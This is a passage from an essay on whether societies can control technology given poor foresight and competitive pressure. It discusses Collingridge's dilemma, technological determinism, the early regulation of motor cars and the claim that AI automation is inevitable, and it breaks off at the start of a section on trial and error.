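# Can technology be controlled, given the limits of prediction and coordination?

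## The argument, and what it means to control a technology

A society controls a technology when it deliberately influences how people develop and use it. Governments do this when they license drivers, cap exhaust emissions or agree with one another not to build a weapon. Philosophers, historians, economists and lawyers have argued for decades over how far such control can reach, and much of the dispute concerns two limits. The first is that people are bad at predicting what a new technology will do once millions use it. The second is that, even when people predict well, the firms and states that could hold back are often competing, so one that holds back loses ground to rivals that don't.

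The two limits together yield an argument that control is not feasible at all:

1. To control a technology is to choose its effects, and nobody can choose effects without foreseeing them.
2. People have repeatedly failed to foresee important effects of technologies.
3. Even where people foresee a harm, preventing it takes joint restraint, and rivals gain by adopting the technology before any rules exist.
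4. So control of technology is not feasible.

Premise (1) was close to official US doctrine in the 1970s. In the *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, Congress declared that policy-makers must, as far as possible, anticipate and understand the consequences of technology. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) described the aim of such assessment as showing policy-makers the direct and indirect effects of an innovation before it was too late to decide wisely. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, judges in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that technology assessment has rarely achieved this. He also lists harms that scientists found late, which are the usual evidence for premise (2). A chemist traced the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust only in the 1950s, and it was the 1970s before others worked out that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans,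 could destroy the ozone layer. By the time of these discoveries, cars and chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use.

Premise (3) combines a point about speed with a point about incentives. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses what writers on regulation call the "pacing problem", in which innovation increasingly outruns the law. Incentives can make this worse when actors face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, where each may do better by going ahead whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone hold back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives two examples of how this could cause damage: weapons that set off an arms race because whoever strikes first gains a decisive advantage, and a profitable process whose harms spread across the world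 and resist regulation.

The limits of prediction and coordination often appear in the same case. Parson's plausible explanation is that the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread over everybody.

Premise (1) is the most doubtful of the three. A government that lowers a speed limit influences how people use cars, even if it cannot predict how many lives the change will save.

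### Five things people call control

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what one means by control, and the word covers at least five things. A society can forgo a technology for good. It can delay the technology until people understand it better. It can change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. It can limit uses, for instance by allowing a chemical in factories and banning it in food. And it can correct a technology after adopting it, by redesigning it, restricting it or withdrawing it. (Limiting and correcting overlap, since many corrections consist of new limits on use.)

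The argument is strongest when control means giving up a technology permanently. A permanent ban fails if even one capable actor breaches it in any year. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, thinks it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviewed attempts to restrict things as different as margarine and nuclear weapons. He counts several as successes but still concludes: "None of the bans have been watertight."

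Neither author concludes that people can do nothing. Bostrom holds that they can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially in what order. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", the hypothesis that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine which capabilities come first, and Sandberg argues that the order can matter enormously. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great epidemics.

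The five kinds of control also require different amounts of foresight and coordination. Changing the order in which technologies are developed requires a good deal of foresight, because someone has to know which technologies are dangerous and which protect. It can require very little coordination, since one government can pay for vaccines on its own. Delay requires less foresight and more coordination. A society that waits doesn't need to know what the effects will be, only that it will know more later, but its rivals have to wait too or they will gain the lead. Limits on use require much less coordination when the harm stays within one country than when it crosses borders. Correction doesn't require a forecast of the particular harm, but somebody has to notice the harm and then be able to act on it. The obstacle to acting is entrenchment, in which investments, habits and interests grow around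 a technology and make it hard to change.

### The motor car

It is much easier to predict that a technology will spread than to predict how people will live with it. People foresaw some effects of the motor car but missed others by half a century. Its spread was widely expected. In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* published a forecast that cars would become cheaper than horses then were and would replace every horse-drawn vehicle, including hearses and street sweepers. James Flink's history *Car Culture* reports that by 1903 the belief that the car would soon supersede the horse was commonplace. But the forecaster in the *Journal* also expected everybody to walk ten miles, and *Locked into the car* (2018), by the Australian academies' council ACOLA, counts sedentary living among the consequences of mass car use.

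Some harms of cars were plain from the start. In Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), a motoring official named dust as the chief cause of the feeling against cars. A member of the House of Commons complained that dust endangered health and damaged property, according to Hansard (1906), the record of British parliamentary debates. People also proposed remedies. According to Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*, the Royal Commission of 1905 made 24 proposals, including a limit of five miles an hour for certain heavy vehicles and a vehicle tax to pay for better roads. Harold Cox, another member of the Commons, asked the government to consider keeping any motor vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on the level off the public highway (Hansard, 1908). A week earlier, he had suggested fitting every car with a sealed device that would shut off the engine and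 apply the brake at the legal limit. The minister replied that the Royal Commission had already considered mechanical limiters, and he cited the engineering difficulties and the expense (Hansard, 13 July 1908).

So in 1908 people knew about the speed and the dust, and they had ideas for dealing with both. Sometimes cost held them back, and sometimes influence did. In the Australian state of Victoria, Clapton found in *Keeping Order* (2004), wealthy motorists helped to postpone motor-car legislation from 1905 until 1910, and the legislators came from the same social class. The people the rules would have restrained had enough power to delay them. None of the three premises quite describes that obstacle, which was neither ignorance of the problem nor a race with a rival state.

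Other effects were unpredictable in 1900, though not all for the same reason. Smog is the clearest case, because nobody yet knew the chemistry and no amount of care would have revealed the danger. Parson points out that scientists have known the basic mechanism of greenhouse warming for more than a century, so to predict climate change, people in 1900 mainly lacked any idea of how much petrol their descendants would burn. A few writers at the time did expect faster travel to scatter the population of cities, as railways had begun to do, but the suburbs that people eventually built depended on decades of decisions about roads, housing and shops that nobody had yet made.

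Governments controlled cars anyway, though much of that control came later. They introduced driving licences and speed limits fairly early, and seat-belt laws and emission limits mostly in the second half of the twentieth century. American legislators at first rejected seat-belt laws out of hand as an imposition on personal freedom, but later passed them. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999) reports that US deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 18 in 1925 to 1.7 in 1997, and presents the fall as a successful public health response to motorization.

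Safety rules probably account for part of the fall in traffic deaths, but certainly not all of it. Deaths per mile fell throughout the twentieth century, according to PBS's *Traffic Deaths*, so they were falling for decades before any state had a seat-belt law. But the annual traffic death rate began to decline markedly only after about 1970, a year in which 52,627 Americans died in traffic.

The car's record is mixed when the argument is tested against the five kinds of control. No major country gave up the car for good, but hardly any wanted to, so this is little evidence about whether they could have. The order was bad, since in Parson's account people put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up. Limits on use and correction after adoption more or less worked to reduce deaths and exhaust. They have worked less well on the physical setting of car use, the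 roads, car parks and repair facilities that ACOLA gives as examples of lock-in.

### What "not feasible" would have to mean

A defender of the argument could correctly reply that all this control came late, took a great deal of money and effort, and left much of the harm in place. But none of this makes control infeasible. Control is infeasible when nothing the relevant people could do would change the outcome. It is burdensome when changing the outcome takes a great deal of money or effort, imperfect when their efforts remove only part of the harm, and late when much of the harm has happened before they act.

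Pessimists often move from saying that control is difficult to saying that it is impossible. They usually cite the British scholar David Collingridge, whose "dilemma of control" is that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change afterwards. But in the 1980 passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that control "has become costly and slow" by the time the consequences are apparent, not that it had become impossible. Parson takes the tension between knowledge and control very seriously, but he thinks history clearly refutes the extreme claim that adequate control is impossible.

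Imperfect control can be well worth having. When cars use less fuel, people drive more. Parson reports that the extra driving cancels up to a third of the fuel savings, which leaves at least two-thirds.

In some cases, however, the milder complaints do amount to infeasibility. Bostrom observes that imperfectly enforced regulation may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does only a little damage. But with destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal, so a ban that works 99 times in 100 has failed. Similarly, Parson counts belated pollution control as a success only if nature does not collapse or change irreversibly before the rules take effect. To get from "late" or "imperfect" to "not feasible", the argument therefore needs the further premise that the harm is irreversible or that one failure is fatal. That premise holds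 for some technologies but not for many others, nor for most of the problems people have had to fix with cars.

### One limit or two

The argument is also ambiguous about how its premises combine. On one reading, controlling a technology requires both foresight and cooperation, so the lack of either is enough to make control impossible. If that is right, premise (3) is unnecessary, because (1) and (2) already yield the conclusion.

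On the other, more modest reading, a society can cope with either limit alone and loses control only when it faces both. People who can cooperate but cannot foresee harms may go slowly, build in wide safety margins and stop when something goes wrong. If they foresee a harm but cooperate badly, they can at least prepare for it separately, each writing rules for their own territory and paying for their own protection. They lose control when the harm is unknown and none of them can risk slowing down to investigate.

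We can tell the readings apart by finding cases where one limit is severe and the other mild. One of Parson's examples is civil nuclear power. Engineers could not reliably calculate the chance of rare, complicated accidents. But the plants were few, competent organizations ran most of them, and almost nobody opposed strict control, so operators could add several redundant layers of protection. Parson calls the resulting safety record a remarkable success, even counting the deaths from Chernobyl. If he is right, poor prediction alone does not make control impossible. He acknowledges, though, that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters.

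His cases of familiar pollutants test the other half of the claim, though less directly. Regulators understood how the pollutants caused harm, but industry resisted, and advocates of control often lost once or twice before winning. Resistance from a domestic industry is a weaker obstacle than rivalry between states with no common government, so these cases don't show whether good foresight can make up for bad coordination between countries.

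Responses to the argument differ in which premises they accept. Those who think nobody can deliberately control technology accept (1), (2) and (3), and therefore the conclusion. Those who think control works by correcting mistakes accept and even insist on (2), but deny (1). They argue that a society can control a technology whose effects it did not foresee if it can easily change course once they appear. A third group accepts (2) as a description of the past but denies (1) as stated, because they think a society can act early if it foresees the main dangers, even without a full forecast. The last two groups still have to answer (3), because rivalry can block a correction as easily as a precaution. They must deny that rivals always gain by going first, or find kinds of control that one actor can use alone.

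## The view that technology cannot be deliberately controlled

Critics call writers who accept the whole argument technological determinists, though few people apply the label to themselves. Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely independently of deliberate choice and then shapes society. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks the view deserves to be taken seriously, and his own version is the most careful one available. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he recalled that the department where he began his doctorate had treated determinism as a straw man.

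The older versions were more sweeping. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote in the 1950s about *la technique*, by which he meant roughly the drive to do everything by whatever method works best. Ellul thought that people do choose, but under coercion, because the demand for efficiency has already determined what they will choose. The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), adding the image of a society adrift on a sea of unintended consequences, where each new invention carries people somewhere they hadn't planned to go. Ellul's account of the pressure for efficiency resembles premise (3), on rivalry, and Winner's account of unintended consequences resembles premise (2), on failures of foresight.

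The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, doubted prohibition for a different reason. He thought that technologies and the sciences behind them were so intertwined that nobody could suppress one harmful branch for long without ending all technological progress. He also thought people could no longer absorb faster progress by spreading over more territory, because its effects had reached the scale of the Earth. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He still thought people could achieve relative safety through a long series of small, correct decisions, which he said would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

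His point about intertwining is only partly convincing. A government can't ban the physics of fission and keep the rest of physics, but building a technology takes more than knowing the science. Sandberg notes that states failed to keep the general secrets of nuclear weapons but still managed to restrict the materials and key components.

### How competition narrows choice

A later generation of historians and sociologists, known as social constructivists, found all this too abstract. When they studied particular inventions closely, they saw people with ideas and interests arguing over designs, and many dead ends. Nobody knew in advance, for example, that the bicycle would look as it does. Dafoe thinks the constructivists answered their own questions well but were wrong to dismiss patterns that are visible only at a larger scale. He compares them to scientists who explain waves by wind and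 thrown rocks, and who dismiss a colleague for correctly observing that the Moon raises the sea because he cannot explain how.

Determinists owed a mechanism too. Dafoe proposed one in 2015 under the name "military–economic adaptationism". In steps, it goes like this:

1. Societies differ in their technologies and ways of living, and people within each society make real choices about both.
2. Any way of living takes resources to sustain and to spread.
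3. When a powerful new technology appears, many societies may ignore it, but eventually one uses it to gain an economic or military advantage.
4. That society's rivals must then adopt the technology as well, or lose resources to it.
5. Leaders who see this coming often adopt early, before anyone has attacked or undersold them.
6. So over long periods and across many societies, powerful technologies spread even where people would have preferred to live without them.

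Step (5) explains why historians who study events up close so rarely observe competitive pressure. Aircraft designers usually learn by testing models in a wind tunnel rather than by crashing aeroplanes, so an observer at their meetings would hear them discuss wings far more than crashes. Similarly, ministers and company directors discuss reform, prestige or efficiency, and the rival who would punish a wrong decision may never have to act. Dafoe replied to the old saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that military and economic competition "forces us through".

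The political scientist Helen Milner and her co-author Sondre Ulvund Solstad make a closely related claim in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so leaders become more willing to speed adoption when states compete more intensely.

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the craft was largely forgotten. Japan kept to this policy for roughly two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that moved upwind without sails. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore, gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval,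 a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe chose the case because its causes are unusually easy to separate. In most others, people have already absorbed the outside pressure, or they imitate powerful neighbours out of admiration.

Japan illustrates the mechanism well, but it also shows that restraint can last a long time. Japan's lasted two hundred years, which is longer than any government today plans ahead, and most people who want to slow a technology would be very happy with twenty. Japan managed this because the sea made it hard to invade, as Dafoe's interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out. The theory therefore implies that restraint is possible, but only as long as something shields the restrained society from its rivals.

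It is unclear whether modern states are more or less sheltered from competition than earlier ones. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot, which should give them more freedom, but nothing shields them from economic competition the way the sea can shield a state from military rivals. Step (3) also limits the mechanism to technologies that give their users a real advantage over others, so it gives no reason to expect that every society must adopt a technology that people merely enjoy.

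Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people with home-made bombs, combined the prediction and competition arguments in a 2016 book. He argued that nobody can steer a complex society because nobody can predict how it will respond. He added that competition favours groups that seize power now over those that hold back for the sake of the distant future. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen found the philosophical premises of Kaczynski's earlier manifesto highly implausible, though he thought some of its worries about technology deserved serious attention. According to a review in American Scientist, the technology writer Kevin Kelly agrees that technology is a self-perpetuating whole, but he thinks it increases people's choices more than it constrains them. The 2016 argument also infers too much from the limits of prediction, because people may still be able to predict the effect of a single measure,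 such as a seat-belt law, even if nobody can predict a society's whole development.

### Whether every technology comes in the end

Dafoe explains why technologies spread once somebody has them. The completion conjecture addresses whether somebody will always get them. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states that, unless people more or less stop doing science and developing technology, they will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

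Bostrom's wording is more cautious than some paraphrases of it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, for example, says that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. That can't be quite right because, as Sandberg points out, the number of potential machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while any civilization has finite resources and time. There must therefore be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Bostrom's version avoids this problem because it concerns important basic capabilities, such as flying or editing genes, and leaves open which devices provide them.

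The conjecture also gives no timescale. Charles Babbage imagined a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, which supports the conjecture. But Sandberg adds that builders in Babbage's time could probably have achieved the precision it required. If so, a feasible and useful machine went unbuilt for more than a century and a half without a ban. That gives people who want to postpone a dangerous technology some reason for hope.

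Bostrom also did not claim that development must continue. His conjecture applies only if it does, so people would not refute it by stopping scientific and technological work everywhere and for good. Von Neumann had already recognized stopping all such work as a way out, and he thought it was the only one, but hardly anybody wants to take it.

### The claim that the path is already fixed

The boldest recent statement of the view is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone now chooses. They compare civilization to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

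They offer three kinds of evidence. One is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice for an almost identical design. The sociologist Robert Merton held that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries are the ones that need explaining. The light bulb fits his view, since two historians cited in Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison.

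Barnett and his co-founders also point to societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilization had been separate from his for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, gridded cities, currency, the number zero, tax officials and standing armies. The co-founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society will find if it keeps looking.

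Their remaining evidence is a record of failed controls. They think the proper test is a technology that gives its users something they can't get elsewhere, so they set aside nuclear power, which they think was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons spread to several countries despite international efforts, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s. Earlier, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. They treat human cloning as a real exception so far, but a weak one, because a country would wait many decades for any advantage from it.

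Proponents of this view conclude that AI systems able to replace workers will come whether or not people would prefer tools that assist them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to clean it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no one present. Firms and countries that refused such machines would therefore fall behind.

Towards the end of their historical case, Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and deny only that people can forgo it entirely. This is a much weaker claim than that the future is fixed. They also close by inviting readers to help accelerate the inevitable by joining their company, which is hiring software engineers. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and hurrying something inevitable makes sense if each year of delay does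 harm. They believe that full automation will bring cures for diseases much sooner. But if extra engineers can bring a technology forward, then fewer would delay it, so the invitation assumes that people can influence when the technology arrives.

### Simultaneous invention and isolated societies

Simultaneous invention shows that inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up metallurgy in 1885, Héroult would still have given the world cheap aluminium at about the same time. This matters for scientists who are considering quitting a dangerous field, since their departure alone may change little. To that extent, simultaneous invention supports premise (3).

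Simultaneous invention is much weaker evidence that joint restraint fails, because nobody tried restraint in any of these cases. Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminium, and no government wanted to stop them. The simultaneous inventors had also inherited much the same science. Their cases suggest that a society that has reached a certain point will probably take the next step, but they don't show whether a society with a different history would have reached that point.

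Other cases count against this view. Sandberg describes "sleeping beauties", technologies that people knew about long before anybody put in the effort to develop them, such as semaphore systems for long-distance signalling. A determinist can answer that some prerequisite, perhaps money or demand, must still have been missing, and that may well be true of semaphores. But if the prerequisites include people wanting the technology enough to pay for it, then human preferences are among the causes of its development.

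Isolated societies such as the Aztecs are better evidence because their histories were separate, but they converged less neatly than the Mechanize founders suggest. In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the founders, Luke Drago examines one of their examples, the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but built no carts or wagons, even where the Maya had laid a causeway more than sixty miles long. Drago rejects the usual explanation, that they had no suitable animals to pull a cart, because people can push handcarts, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years, and that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never built states.

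The determinist's best answer to Drago is that the Aztec empire fell within two years of Cortés's arrival. Disease and local allies did much of the damage, so better technology alone doesn't explain the conquest, but it fits the broader pattern Dafoe describes. Isolated societies can differ for centuries, but the differences that matter for power tend to disappear once the societies come into contact. Drago's own explanation of the missing states also supports the determinist, because he says those societies lacked the kind of competition that produces states.

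This is a strong reply, but it requires the determinist to give up the convergence argument and rely on competition instead. If contact with rivals makes societies alike, then it is wrong to say that each would have found the same technologies by itself.

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas considers whether premodern cases should count as evidence. He has collected examples of surprising technological paths, such as Cahokia in North America, which became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without a writing system. He finds that people tend to dismiss such examples on the grounds that the societies were not properly technological. He examines possible reasons for excluding them, including their lack of lasting monuments and their failure to survive, and finds none satisfactory. The most serious is that only the path to the industrial revolution matters. The economic historian Robert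 Heilbroner gave a version of this argument when he wrote that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent because no "economic force field" was guiding it. Maas replies that scholars still disagree about whether the revolution depended on coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement, so nobody can say which earlier paths were relevant.

That answers one form of the objection. But a determinist can drop the industrial revolution and argue only that modern states, unlike the people of Cahokia, trade with one another and arm against one another in a single system. On this view, Cahokia shows what a society sheltered from such competition could do, and no large society is now so sheltered. Maas would probably reply that we judge which societies were competitive by looking at the survivors, and that poorly equipped peoples sometimes brought down advanced ones, as the Sea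 Peoples did in the collapse at the end of the Bronze Age. This is a fair warning against assuming that the better technology always won, but competition that does not always favor it can still exert strong pressure over several centuries. Maas's evidence seriously weakens the claim that each problem has one efficient solution, but it weakens Dafoe's argument much less.

### How much depends on the path

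Economists treat the same dispute as a question about path dependence, or how much a technology's starting point affects where it ends up. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould predicted that if the history of life were rewound and run again, the result would be radically different. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy draws on many lines of research on innovation to ask whether the same is true of technology.

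Clancy's case for strong path dependence starts with the observation that inventors make new technologies largely by combining old ones. From 100 components one can choose 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples, and about 10^30 sets of any size, so nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them. Clancy thinks the search has been rather haphazard, and that a few of the options people do find get an early lead for accidental reasons. A technology with many users then attracts more money and research, which improve it, and the improvements attract more users.

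Clancy then gives reasons why the path might matter less than this suggests. Useful combinations may be rare, so searchers who start in different places end up at the same few. Nature's regularities are the same for everyone, and there are probably many routes to discovering them. Human inventors, unlike biological evolution, can also look ahead. On balance, he expects that major technological paradigms would eventually turn up in any rerun of history, but that policy can probably greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies.

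A determinist could mostly accept the first half of this judgment, which is close to the completion conjecture. Dafoe goes further and suspects that many claims of path dependence are overstated, such as the common claim that early investment could have given us electric cars or cheap wind power many decades ago. He thinks some paths were much more viable than others, and that societies would mostly have ended up on them anyway. In AI, researchers had the basic ideas about training neural networks long before those ideas were of much use, because computing power was too expensive. Once it was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody would have found the breakthroughs before long. If that is the general pattern, inventors and governments can affect when a technology arrives within a certain period, but they can't shift that period by much.

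The second half of Clancy's judgment is much harder for Barnett and his co-founders to accept, because they say that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order. Clancy, who reviews much more research than they do, thinks policy can change that order. They have no good answer to this. Simultaneous invention can show that a technology tends to arrive soon after the ones it depends on, but not which of two independent technologies, such as vaccines and ocean-going ships, must come first.

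Drago offers renewable energy as a modern case of changing the order. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power before it could compete, and kept paying until scale and experience had brought the costs down. Determinists answer that energy has many substitutes, and Barnett and his colleagues already agree that societies can choose when substitutes exist. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a society can sometimes gain the ability to refuse a technology by deliberately creating a substitute for it.

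### Is the view unfalsifiable?

Drago's most serious charge is that no evidence could count against the view. If a society does without some technology, the determinist can say that not enough time has passed, or that the technology can't have offered a decisive advantage, since otherwise somebody would have developed it.

The complaint about time is correct in that no finite stretch of history can refute the claim that something will eventually happen. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* describes a magazine cover story from March 1998 about a fictional clone born in 1999. More than a quarter of a century later there is no such child, but this doesn't refute the completion conjecture. Kelly, who believes in inevitability, admits that a convincing proof would require running history more than once. Still, evidence can make a claim more or less likely even if it can't refute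 it. If people went on obtaining most of the capabilities they had once thought possible, that would be some evidence for the conjecture, and a long list of important, feasible capabilities that nobody had pursued for centuries would be evidence against it.

The complaint about decisive advantage is more damaging, and to answer it the determinist needs to judge the advantage in advance. A general in 1945, for example, could see without hindsight that atomic bombs were far more powerful than ordinary ones. One could therefore list the technologies that experts at the time expected to bring quick and overwhelming advantages, and then count how many of them capable states gave up. Barnett and his colleagues instead pick their examples after the fact and explain the exceptions individually, so Drago is right about their essay as it stands.

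The same criticism would not apply to Dafoe's theory, which can be tested. It predicts that societies exposed to strong rivals will adopt powerful technologies faster than sheltered ones, and that sheltered societies will stop restraining technology once they lose that protection. If Milner and Solstad had found that threatened states adopt technology no faster than secure ones, that would have been evidence against the mechanism Dafoe proposes.

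Drago also suspects the motives behind the view. He calls it "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God settles who is saved before anyone is born, and says that it excuses people from responsibility for what they build. He runs an AI company himself, which hopes to sell people tools that keep them in work. *Prophets of Inevitability*, in MIT Technology Review, raises the related worry that citizens who hear that a technology is inevitable will stop taking part in decisions about it. Belief in inevitability could then be self-fulfilling. That is a reason to be careful about spreading the belief, but it isn't evidence about whether the belief was correct to begin with. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history also need to know what will be hard to change, or they will waste their efforts.

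### Which kinds of control the view rules out

The view is most convincing as an argument that people cannot give up a technology for good. Dafoe's mechanism, the completion conjecture and the record that the Mechanize founders cite all support this, at least for technologies that offer large advantages and have no good substitute, in a world with several capable rivals. Every rival would have to hold back indefinitely. Sandberg thinks the danger of the conjecture is a good reason to use coordinated action to try to stop it from coming true, but he isn't hopeful.

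Societies can still delay a technology, as Barnett and his colleagues concede and as Japan did for two centuries. According to this view, the length of the delay depends on how exposed a society is to rivals, so a country that waits alone in fierce competition should expect only a short delay.

Determinists disagree about whether people can change the order in which technologies arrive. The Mechanize founders say they can't. Dafoe doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it is hard, more because of the foresight it requires than because of rivalry. Somebody has to identify two viable paths, which is knowledge that investors would pay a great deal for, and then predict where each leads. The market may also undo the gain. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, which made the systems both better behaved and more useful as products. Dafoe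 suggests that without those researchers, companies might have had the technique perhaps two years later, because they needed it to sell anything. He still considers safety research a very good bet, if people choose work that the market would not fund in time.

Limits on use mostly survive competition as well. Competition undermines a limit when the forbidden use is what gives the advantage. A country loses very little to its neighbours by banning a chemical in food while allowing it in factories, or by requiring drivers to wear seat belts. But an army that gives up its most effective weapon is at a disadvantage against armies that keep it.

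The same distinction applies to correcting a technology after it has been adopted. Rivals have no particular reason to punish a society for making its cars cleaner, unless the cleaner cars cost much more to produce. But if the only adequate correction is to withdraw a technology on which the society's wealth or defence depends, withdrawing it while rivals keep it is as hard as refusing to adopt it would have been, and by then the society has also built its factories, cities and armed forces around it.

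## The view that control works by correcting mistakes

Established technologies are hard to withdraw. Determinists see this as another way control can fail, while other writers see it as a reason to adopt technologies carefully, so that they stay easy to change or withdraw. These writers accept that foresight is poor, but deny premise (1), that control requires foresight.

The main statement of this view is David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which introduced the dilemma of control. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. As a result, the book is now known mainly for giving a reason to think technology can't be controlled, rather than for its account of how to control it.

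### The dilemma

Collingridge started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. Somebody must know about the harm or see it coming, and people must still be able to alter the technology enough to prevent it. The conditions rarely hold at the same time, because people usually learn of the harm only after the technology has become hard to change.

Collingridge's full statement of this dilemma is more pessimistic than the abridged quotation that Genus and Stirling use. Sollie's *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes the full statement, which describes controlling a technology as "difficult, and not rarely impossible". Collingridge thought control was sometimes, but not always, impossible, and he spent much of his book on how to make it possible more often.

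His example was the car. He thought that people in 1908 could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have predicted its effects on air quality or social life. By his own day, they knew the effects but could hardly change the car. Change was harder in 1908 than he thought, since speed limiters were rejected in Britain and legislation was delayed in Victoria. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about timing, knowledge and power. The early history of the car mostly casts doubt on the assumption about power, since a young technology can already have influential supporters.

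### Deciding under ignorance

Most people who tried to escape the dilemma wanted better forecasts. They usually used Bayesian decision theory, in which they would list the possible outcomes, give each a probability, choose the action with the best expected result and revise the probabilities as evidence came in. Collingridge thought this was hopeless for new technologies. A planner in 1908, for example, would not have listed smog from car exhaust as a possible outcome, and so could not have given it a probability. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, where people know what might happen.

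Collingridge based this view on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory and can only try to find its errors. Collingridge similarly argued that nobody can show in advance that a decision about a new technology is right, so people should arrange to find out quickly if it is wrong. He opposed what he called the "justificationist" model, under which a decision is rational only if somebody can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling add that this model puts strong pressure on people to hide how much they don't know.

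### What makes a decision easy to correct

Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), a technology has this property when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage while it lasts, and they can undo the damage quickly and cheaply. He also recommended flexibility, which means keeping other options available, and insensitivity to error, which means that a wrong choice costs only slightly more than the right one would have. He regarded being easy to correct, being easy to control and keeping options open as the same thing.

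A country that expects to need much more electricity can build one enormous power station over ten years, or a series of small ones that take two years each. If demand stops growing in year four, a country building small stations can stop, while one building the enormous station has to choose between finishing a station it doesn't need and writing off what it has spent. Electricity from the small stations is probably more expensive, because they give up economies of scale. Collingridge accepted this cost, and wrote that flexibility is generally expensive.

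He thought people could recognize inflexible technologies in advance by their long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. People can check for these signs without forecasting what will go wrong. He applied them to system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle.

Planners can also trap themselves in what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear shortages, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. The planners' forecast then looks correct, so they make another generous one. Efficiency measures and smaller, more varied sources look risky because the planners consider only the harm of having too little power.

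Experts with a stake in an established technology may also resist criticism. One authority dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s, and his mistaken threshold for safe exposure became the accepted one. Collingridge therefore wanted people with opposing interests to keep scrutinizing decisions for as long as debate was still useful.

Collingridge also recognized competition as an obstacle, whether between firms, states or regional blocs. Genus and Stirling explain that, in his view, competition narrows the range of options and makes influential people less critical. Rivals decide that one technology is the future, compete to perfect it and stop looking for alternatives. This probably happens a lot, but premise (3) describes a different problem, in which a state may see the danger clearly and still lose by acting on it alone. In 1992 Collingridge wrote that learning by trial and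 error requires coordination between interest groups that share power, each with a veto. Groups within a democracy can share power in roughly this way, but a state has no veto over what its rivals build.

### Trial and error as policy

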